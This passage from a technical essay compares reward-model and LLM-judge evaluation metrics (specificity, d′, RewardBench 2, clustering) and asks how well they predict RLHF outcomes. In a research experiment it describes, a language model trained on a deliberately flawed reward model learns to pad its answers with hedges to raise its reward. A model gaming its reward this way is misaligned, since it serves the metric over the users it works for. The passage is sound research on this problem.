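$D$ is discriminative ability, the share of unequal pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher by more than the tolerance. Spec is specificity, the share of equal pairs that the reward model treats as equal. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

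Specificity has another meaning in medical testing and in some work on LLM judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it for the share of wrong answers that a judge marks as wrong. They show that a raw score mixes two kinds of error in that setting too. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a language model that is right half the time will have a measured accuracy of 60%.

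For reward models, the mixing follows from listing the ways to be correct. Suppose a test includes both equal and unequal pairs, and accuracy is the share in which the scores have the same relation as the true qualities. A verdict is correct if the answers are equal and score equally, if the first is better and scores higher, or if the second is better and scores higher. The last two cases are mirror images, so if a share $t$ of the pairs is equal,

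$$\text{accuracy} = t\,\mathrm{Spec}(0) + (1-t)\,D(0).$$

With $t$ = 0.4, a reward model that orders 95% of unequal pairs correctly but never gives two answers the same score is 57% accurate. A coarse judge with a discriminative ability of 48% and a specificity of 70% would also be 57% accurate. When a benchmark contains no equal pairs, the first term is zero and accuracy equals $D(0)$.

A reward model can have perfect accuracy on unequal pairs and still have poor specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues consider a model whose scores for each class are spread evenly around the class average, by up to half the gap between neighbouring averages. The classes' scores never overlap, so the better answer always scores higher. Yet with a tolerance of one tenth of the gap, specificity is only 19%.

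The main example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six of the eight candidate answers are correct, two naming singles champions and four naming doubles champions. The reward model Skywork V1 gives Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the doubles champion Robert Farah −19.3, a gap of 18 points between two correct answers. Jack Sock, who did not win, gets −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

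Another model, ArmoRM, uses a much smaller scale. It gives Djokovic 0.084, Simona Halep 0.074, the four doubles champions 0.048, 0.042, 0.032 and 0.031, and the two wrong names 0.035 and 0.031. These eight answers form 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and 16 pairs with no true difference (15 with two right answers and one with two wrong answers). Viswanathan and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.008. The table repeats their calculation and adds three other tolerances.

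| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| 0.008 | 58% | 19% | 39% |
| 0.02 | 33% | 50% | 42% |
| 0.06 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The reward model is the same in every row. The average is highest in the last row, where the tolerance is so wide that every pair counts as a tie.

### A taster's threshold and an evaluator's tolerance

The tolerance ε does the same job as τ. When the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, Viswanathan and colleagues obtain

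$$D(\varepsilon) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho(1-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon) = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt2}\right) - 1,$$

where ρ is their symbol for δ and ε is a fraction of the gap between the classes. Setting τ = ερ turns these into the 2-AC formulas. Discriminative ability is the probability of naming the better item, and specificity is the probability of answering "no difference" on a placebo pair.

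The experimenter has to estimate a taster's threshold because it is part of how the taster behaves. A reward model only outputs scores, so the evaluator chooses the tolerance. The next table shows how much that choice matters for a weak and a strong reward model.

| Tolerance, in units of noise (τ) | Specificity | Discriminative ability, δ = 1 | Discriminative ability, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 76% | 98% |
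| 0.5 | 28% | 64% | 96% |
| 1 | 52% | 50% | 92% |
| 2 | 84% | 24% | 76% |

In this model, specificity depends only on the size of the tolerance relative to the noise, so the two reward models have the same specificity when that ratio is the same. Published specificities are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluators set their tolerances the same way. One solution is to fix the specificity first. If an evaluator widens each model's tolerance until 80% of equal pairs count as equal, the weak model's discriminative ability is 28% and the strong one's is 80%.

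### Scoring questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2's Ties subset contains pairs with no true difference. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 prompts with some help from AI models. Each prompt has one or more right answers and at least three wrong ones. A reward model passes the accuracy check on a prompt if it scores every right answer above every wrong one. It passes the margin check if the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the spread among the right answers. The final score weights accuracy at 0.6 and margin at 0.4.

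Suppose three right answers score 5.0, 4.2 and 3.0 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1.5. The reward model passes the accuracy check but fails the margin check, because the gap of 1.5 between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one is smaller than the spread of 2.0 among the right answers. It therefore gets 0.6. If the wrong answers scored 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the gap would be 2.5 and the reward model would get full marks, even though its scores for equally good answers would still differ by up to two points.

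The official score allows such spread as long as the gap is larger, and Viswanathan and colleagues think this is too lenient for training. They rescale the scores for each prompt and treat two as equal if they differ by at most 10% of the spread. If the spread is taken to be the full range of scores, the reward model with full marks would have a specificity of 50% by that standard, because all the wrong answers count as tied with each other but none of the right ones do.

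The two methods give very different impressions of Skywork V1. It passes the accuracy check on 99.0% of Ties prompts and has a discriminative ability of 99.2%, but its specificity is only 42.4%. The other three reward models in the study have specificities between 35% and 45%.

### Grouping scores into clusters

Viswanathan and colleagues try to raise specificity without retraining the reward model. Their method replaces the scores for a prompt with a few ranks, so that answers of about the same quality get the same reward. It first estimates how uncertain each score is with Monte Carlo dropout, scoring the answer four times with a random 2% of the network switched off. If two scores have means $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the probability that they are really within a distance Δ of each other is

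$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right).$$

The method then builds clusters in which every pair exceeds a minimum probability. All answers in a cluster get the same rank, with the lowest cluster ranked lowest. For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 points and the minimum probability is 80%. Viswanathan and colleagues chose these settings using just 13 handwritten prompts.

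If dropout gives each Wimbledon score a standard deviation of 2, the scores for Djokovic (−1.3) and the doubles champion Hsieh Su-wei (−8.2) have an 86% probability of being within 10 points of each other, so the two can share a cluster. For Djokovic and Juan Sebastián Cabal (−15.4), the probability is only 7%, so they can't. Cabal and Farah end up in the lower cluster with the two wrong names. Clustering removes some false differences, but it also erases the true difference between Cabal and the wrong names.

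The same trade appears across the Ties subset. Each cell in the middle columns gives discriminative ability and then specificity.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Clustered scores | Official Ties score, raw and clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% / 42.4% | 97.4% / 52.5% | 80.2 / 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% / 45.2% | 96.0% / 50.4% | 71.4 / 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0% / 41.4% | 82.6% / 78.5% | 67.7 / 45.1 |
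| ArmoRM | 93.3% / 35.4% | 85.4% / 56.0% | 49.4 / 43.7 |

For all four models, clustering raises the average of the two new measures but lowers the official score. The official score falls mainly because a single wrong answer in the same cluster as a right one is enough to fail the accuracy check. Averaging the four dropout scores without clustering doesn't help, so any benefit must come from the clustering.

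We can use the 2-AC formulas to check whether the clustered scores are more sensitive or just more cautious. For Skywork V1, the sensitivity δ falls from 4.2 with raw scores to 3.8 with clustered scores, while the threshold τ rises from 0.8 to 1.0. For GRM, δ falls from 3.4 to 3.1 and τ rises from 0.8 to 1.8. In all four models τ rises and δ falls slightly, as we would expect if clustering mostly widens the tolerance.

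This conversion is rough because clustered scores are whole numbers and the normal model fits even the raw scores badly. The normal model predicts that tripling the tolerance would raise Skywork V1's raw average from 71% to about 90%, but Viswanathan and colleagues report that a 10% tolerance gave the best raw results in most settings. Plotting both measures over many tolerances would show more clearly whether clustering does anything that a wider tolerance would not.

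They prove that ideal two-level scores have a better average than raw scores under the normal model, assuming that the threshold lies exactly midway between the classes and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between them. A larger tolerance can reverse this result. For a weak reward model with δ = 1, raw scores with a tolerance of 1.9 times the gap average 54.2%, while two-level scores average 52.6%. The average is also a questionable target, since a model that scores every answer the same gets 50%.

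The published specificity for Skywork V1 also needs checking. It is 52.5% in the main results but 43.6% in an appendix that varies the number of dropout samples, even with the default four samples. If the lower figure is correct, there is almost no improvement over the raw 42.4%.

### Training on clustered rewards

Training a language model on the rewards tests more directly whether false differences matter. In their first experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model with a known flaw. In 80% or 90% of its training pairs, the preferred answer was the one that followed instructions. In the rest, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The researchers then trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on either the raw or the clustered rewards.

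With raw rewards, the language model followed instructions better at first, but its performance then declined as it learned to hedge. Its answer to a riddle about a place that is easy to enter but hard to leave began "I am a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar", and later versions used "possibly" in every sentence. With clustered rewards, the model hedged less, and its answer settled on "I am a Casino".

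Clipping extreme rewards, a simpler remedy, worked well when 10% of the pairs favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%. The experiment shows that a language model can learn from a small, consistent preference between equally correct answers. Because the experimenters introduced that preference themselves, the result doesn't indicate how common such flaws are.

A second experiment used the four existing reward models, 60,000 prompts and three benchmarks of mathematics and instruction following. It tested two settings for the penalty on drifting from the starting model, giving 24 comparisons, each based on three training runs. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them. Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as unchanged and report no significant losses.

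The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, suggest that clustering mainly prevents collapses. With the stronger penalty, the language model trained on ArmoRM's raw scores averaged 20.8%, down from 47.2% before training, and clustering raised the average to 45.1%. For Skywork V1, which caused no collapse, clustering raised the average only from 51.9% to 52.6%.

The claim of "no significant losses" is weak because there were so few runs. Clustering lowered Skywork V2's MATH average from 51.6% to 33.4% under the stronger penalty, but one of the three runs had collapsed, so the standard deviation was 28.3 points and the drop did not count as significant. All the experiments also used one language model and one training algorithm. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that clustering could slow learning and limit a model's peak ability. Clustering also made training about 15% slower.

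### Invariance and sensitivity in LLM judges

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar pair of measures to LLM judges. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence supported, then edited the claims. Some edits, such as changing the formatting or the order of clauses, should not affect the verdict, while others, such as changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "in all basins", should. Invariance, $S$, is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged. Sensitivity, $R$, is the share of meaningful edits that change it.

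Three people compared the original and edited claims without knowing which was which. Chen and colleagues kept the 246 meaningful and 96 harmless edits that a majority agreed had the intended effect. They had each judge give a numerical grade and chose the cut-off so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90. On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the meaningful changes. The detection rate was 0.383 for edits that widened a claim, 0.262 for those that made it more confident and 0.210 for those that removed a hedge.

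Chen and colleagues argue against combining $S$ and $R$ into one number. A judge that never changes its verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, while one that changes it after every edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. Both average 0.5, but neither is useful. The cut-off also matters, because a worse judge with a loose cut-off can have a higher $R$ than a better judge with a strict one.

A low $R$ can therefore reflect caution as well as insensitivity. If a judge changes its verdict when two grades differ by more than a threshold τ, and the normal model holds, the average $S$ and $R$ correspond to a τ of 2.7 and a δ of about 2, which would be a fairly large difference in a taste test. Claude Haiku 4.5, with an $R$ of 0.561, has a δ of about 2.7, and Llama 4 Scout, with an $R$ of 0.093, has a δ of about 1.4. These conversions are approximate because some judges used only a few distinct grades,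 but they suggest that the best and worst judges differ in sensitivity by a factor of about two, although their $R$ values differ by a factor of six.

### When "equal" answers are not equal

Unlike two cups of lemonade from the same jug, two answers are equal only because someone labelled them so, and a reward model that consistently prefers one may be responding to a real difference that the label misses. A person who asks for a Wimbledon winner may be happier with Djokovic than with a doubles champion they have never heard of. Skywork V1 and ArmoRM both ranked Djokovic first among the five correct names other than Halep, and their orders differed only in that Cabal and Farah were swapped. This agreement is unlikely to be random, but it could come from a preference that users share or just from the fame of the names in the models' training data.

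Viswanathan and colleagues reply that average human preferences between equally useful answers should usually be equal. They attribute any differences to personal context, subjective interpretation or harmful bias. That is plausible for colours of the rainbow, but it depends on the labels capturing everything useful about an answer. The measure also treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equal, although "pink" is arguably a better guess at a rainbow colour than "Tuesday".

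Labels of "no difference" can be wrong. Chen and colleagues at first treated padding, such as adding "as is well known", as a harmless edit. Their annotators, who didn't know the purpose of the edits, found that 67.4% of a first batch of 46 had changed the claim, because the added words asserted something that was not in the evidence. A judge that reacted to them would have looked unstable when it was right. After a filter removed such phrases, the share fell to 10.9%. Even then, one annotator thought that explaining a term more precisely changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did.

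A blind test with people would help settle such cases. An evaluator could show them the supposedly equal answers, allow "no preference", and mix in pairs that differ only trivially, such as by a line break. If people report a preference equally often on both kinds of pair, and those preferences split evenly between the two answers, the label is probably right. If most people prefer the answer the reward model scores higher, the answers differ in a way the label doesn't record. If people report a preference more often than on the trivial pairs but disagree about which answer is better, the difference is real, but there may be no single correct order for a reward model to learn.

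The reward model's own behaviour can also help show whether a preference comes from the model or from a difference in quality that the labels missed. An evaluator could rewrite each answer in several ways and check whether the preference follows the content or the wording. They could also compare reward models built from different language models, as Malik and colleagues did with 977 prompts and answers from eight language models. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or a closely related one, higher than other reward models did. A preference that changes with the base model in this way is more likely to come from the reward model than from a missed difference.

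## What a change of score alters, and whether it predicts training results

When reward models are all tested on the same best-of-four items, converting their accuracies to d′ doesn't change their ranking, as with the RewardBench 2 scores converted earlier. Any statistic that depends only on the ranking also stays the same. If accuracy has a Spearman correlation (a correlation between ranks) of 0.40 with the quality of the language models that developers go on to train, so does d′. The only exceptions are scores that software sets to zero or caps. Converting the scores of a single-format benchmark therefore can't improve a developer's guess about which reward model will give the best training results.

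The conversion changes comparisons between formats and the size of the gaps between scores, especially near the ceiling. Because the gaps change, the conversion can also reverse the order of two models when their scores are averaged over several domains.

### Two models with an average of 76.5

In Malik and colleagues' main table, the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and the LLM judge Claude Opus 4 both score 76.5 overall. The next table leaves out the Ties domain, which has its own scoring rule, and converts the scores for the other five with the 4-AFC curve.

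| Domain | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.1% / 1.65 | 82.7% / 2.02 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 41.9% / 0.58 | 41.9% / 0.58 |
| Math | 69.9% / 1.49 | 74.9% / 1.68 |
| Safety | 96.4% / 3.11 | 89.5% / 2.42 |
| Focus | 90.3% / 2.47 | 86.2% / 2.21 |
| Average | 74.5% / 1.86 | 75.0% / 1.78 |

Opus leads INF-ORM by half a point in average accuracy, but INF-ORM leads by 0.08 in average d′. Opus is ahead by 8.6 points in Factuality and INF-ORM by 6.9 points in Safety. In d′ these leads are 0.4 and 0.7, because the Safety scores are closer to the ceiling, where the same difference in accuracy is a larger difference in d′. Correcting for guessing keeps Opus ahead, with an average of 0.67 to INF-ORM's 0.66, because the correction is linear and all five domains have the same chance level.

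Either lead could be due to chance. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the difference in average d′ has a standard error of about 0.07 and a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Both models answered the same items and probably share some mistakes, which would narrow the interval, but it would exclude zero only if their results had a correlation of at least about 0.65. The half-point lead in accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 points and depends on weighting each domain equally. If every item counts equally, INF-ORM leads by 81.0% to 80.9%.

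The 4-AFC curve also suits Opus less well. Its Safety and Focus scores don't correspond to whole numbers of correct items, so they probably include the fractions of a point that Malik and colleagues give for tied ratings. That would mean Opus rated each answer separately from 1 to 10, a coarse scale that often produces ties. Malik and colleagues also warn that the safety filters of commercial models may have blocked some Safety requests. If Opus missed about 21 of the 450 Safety items because of filters rather than misjudgements, its average d′ would equal INF-ORM's. The averages would also be equal if Opus had answered 3% of all items at random, for example because its output was unusable. The two models have different strengths, and the data don't show which is better overall.

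### Picking answers and training on scores

An evaluator can check a benchmark by comparing its scores with how well reward models perform in use. Malik and colleagues started with best-of-N sampling. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, including mathematics, coding and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The average quality of each model's picks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The 95% interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91 if the 113 models were independent, but many share a base model or training data.

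A Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line, so converting accuracy to d′ could raise or lower it slightly. The guessing correction would not change it within any one format. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got more of the 16 answers right, which left fewer wrong answers for the reward models to rule out. The correlation may therefore be lower for a developer using a strong model.

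Smaller studies give much less certain results. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.70 between its own scores and best-of-N results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2, and suggests that it is the more reliable predictor. The published p-values imply that only nine reward models were compared, far too few to distinguish 0.63 from 0.70. *Personalized RewardBench* claims to be a faithful predictor based on six reward models, with correlations of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Random rankings of six models would produce correlations at least that high about a third and a quarter of the time, respectively. Testing each model on about a thousand pairs per domain gives a more precise estimate of its accuracy, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

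Malik and colleagues got very different results with reinforcement learning. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1. Nine of the reward models came from the same family as the language model and had learned from preferences on similar prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint over several training settings, which may hide some differences between reward models.

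Across the same 17 reward models, the Spearman correlation with RewardBench 2, calculated from the published scores, is 0.79 for best-of-16 and −0.04 for PPO. The Pearson correlation for PPO is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without one reward model that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on flipped preferences. A low benchmark score can indicate a very bad reward model, but above a moderate level the score does little to predict the outcome of PPO. Other accuracy benchmarks showed the same pattern.

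The correlation is low partly because reward models are built from different language models. The table compares reward models that differ in this way but were trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of passes.

| Training data | Built from | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork and Tulu preferences | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
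| Skywork and Tulu preferences | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu preferences | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu preferences | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |

The reward models built from Llama Instruct did better on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but much worse in PPO. Poor discrimination between the starting model's answers is unlikely to explain the PPO results, because best-of-16 used answers from that same model, though to different prompts. The cause may be the size of the rewards or new kinds of answers that appear only during training. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

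LLM judges with similar accuracy can also produce different training results. *R-Align* (2026) used two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same language model in separate runs. The judges had similar accuracies on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the language model's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

### The spread of the rewards

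Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking every gap between them to a tenth of its size would not change which answer is chosen. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers a language model would write to one prompt. If those answers all get nearly the same score, the scores provide little training signal, even if they rank the answers correctly.

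They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified language model, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate one works because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others, even though it orders nearly all the other pairs wrongly.

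In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the "true" reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth was the true reward with the gaps between scores reduced but the ranking unchanged. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances. The table shows three of the six, with d′ calculated from pairwise accuracy.

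| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% (d′ 0.58) | 63.0% (d′ 0.47) |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% (d′ 0.31) | 76.2% (d′ 1.01) |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with reward variance, 0.20 with accuracy on the language model's own answers and −0.54 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.83. With six reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so these figures are only suggestive. The compressed reward model also lowers the correlations for accuracy, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. The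 clearest result is that this model ranked every pair correctly but led to slower progress than less accurate models.

High variance doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between language models.

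### Could d′ capture this?

d′ doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, even when calculated from margins. If every gap between a reward model's scores for each prompt shrinks by a factor of ten, its d′ stays the same, but its reward variance falls to a hundredth of its previous value.

However, d′ does contain information that reward variance lacks. Suppose a language model writes a good answer with probability $p$ and a bad one otherwise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores among equally good answers, and let good answers score δσ higher on average. The variance of the scores is then

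$$\sigma^2\bigl[1+p(1-p)\,\delta^2\bigr].$$

With δ = 1 and $p$ = ½, noise accounts for 80% of this. A reward model that assigned random scores could have a high variance too. What should help training is the part of the variation that goes with quality, which is the covariance between the score and whether the answer is good:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = p(1-p)\,\delta\,\sigma.$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* that if one training step raises the probability of each answer in proportion to how far its reward is above average, any feature of the answers changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward. When that feature is quality, d′ is one of three factors in the predicted change. A reward model with δ = 2 and σ = 0.25 is right on 92% of pairs, but the formula predicts that it improves the language model half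 as fast as one with δ = 1 and σ = 1, which is right on only 76%. The usual form of GRPO, another common training algorithm, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt, which removes σ, so d′ should matter more there.

The results of Razin and colleagues give reason not to take this formula too literally. If the scores and the true reward are roughly normal, an accuracy of 66.0% on the language model's own answers implies that the scores and the true reward have a correlation of 0.48. Multiplying this by the standard deviation of the scores gives 0.38 for the first reward model in the table. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the compressed one and 0.51 for the uncompressed true reward, so the formula predicts that training on the true reward will start fastest. But in the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models did better than the true reward. The formula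 ignores the fact that training changes a network's parameters, which affects many related answers at once.

d′ also does not measure calibration, which is how closely the probabilities implied by a reward model's scores match how often it is right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, doubling every score turns a predicted 73% preference into 88% without changing accuracy or d′. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) criticises benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 for not measuring calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2's four-answer items and found that better-calibrated models tend to have higher overall benchmark scores.

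### Mistakes that do no harm

Accuracy and d′ also count every wrong ranking of the same kind of pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some mistakes barely affect training and others speed it up. Scoring a bad answer too high usually does no harm if the score is still below the language model's current average, because training will still make that answer less likely. Mistakes about answers the language model almost never writes also have little effect.

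A reward model's mistake can help training when the language model gives a mediocre answer much more often than the best one. In one simulation, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. With these correct rewards, the language model first learns to give mostly the mediocre answer, and progress then stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the language model moves straight to the best answer. This reward model would be less accurate, since it couldn't tell mediocre answers from bad ones, but the language model would learn faster.

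Shang and colleagues based a new score, harm-aware accuracy, on the first observation. It counts an item as correct if the good answer scores highest or if every bad answer scores below the language model's average. Unlike d′, this score can change the ranking of reward models on a single benchmark. The usual guessing correction would be wrong for it because its chance level is different. A reward model that gives random scores will pass 62.5% of pairs and 29.7% of best-of-four items if the language model's average lies at the median of those scores.

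Four language models were each trained with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation below about 0.56 isn't significant at the 5% level. Weighting the items by how likely the language model was to write the answers did not consistently improve the predictions.

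### Measuring on the language model's own answers

The most successful forecasts so far come from scoring the language model's own answers instead of a fixed benchmark. Wang and colleagues edited a reward model to make eight versions that differed in how much they favoured features such as headers, lists and closing summaries. As a placebo, they retrained a ninth version in the same way without changing those preferences. They then trained language models from six starting points with each of the nine versions, 54 runs in total, and fixed their predictions before the first run.

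The covariance between each feature and the change in reward explained 82% of the changes in headers, lists and length after 200 training steps. Predictions from the reward model's preference for each feature explained only 50%, mainly because they missed changes in length. Both figures exclude two of the eight edits, which made answers grow until many hit the length limit. Wang and colleagues had set this exclusion rule in advance.

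An RM-Bench style effect is closer to the second kind of prediction, because it measures a preference on fixed answers. A strong preference for headers will have little immediate effect on a language model that never writes them or always writes the same number of them. The covariance accounts for this.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also measured reward quality during training, using 25,600 answers per run to problems with known solutions. Its LLM judge ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than a standard judge did at every level of difficulty. An evaluator could convert such rankings to d′ to see whether sensitivity falls as the language model changes. The judge's average reward never rose above the language model's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the language model was learning to exploit the judge. However, only part of the improvement in the reward carried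 over to the language model's performance.

Measurements on the language model's answers can also go out of date during training. Wang and colleagues used their covariance to rank the edits by how much each would widen the gap between the reward used in training and a reward from stronger judges. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the edited versions had reversed, although the ranking of three genuine upgrades to the reward model held. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the covariance partway through training, some of the incentives had grown and others had changed direction.
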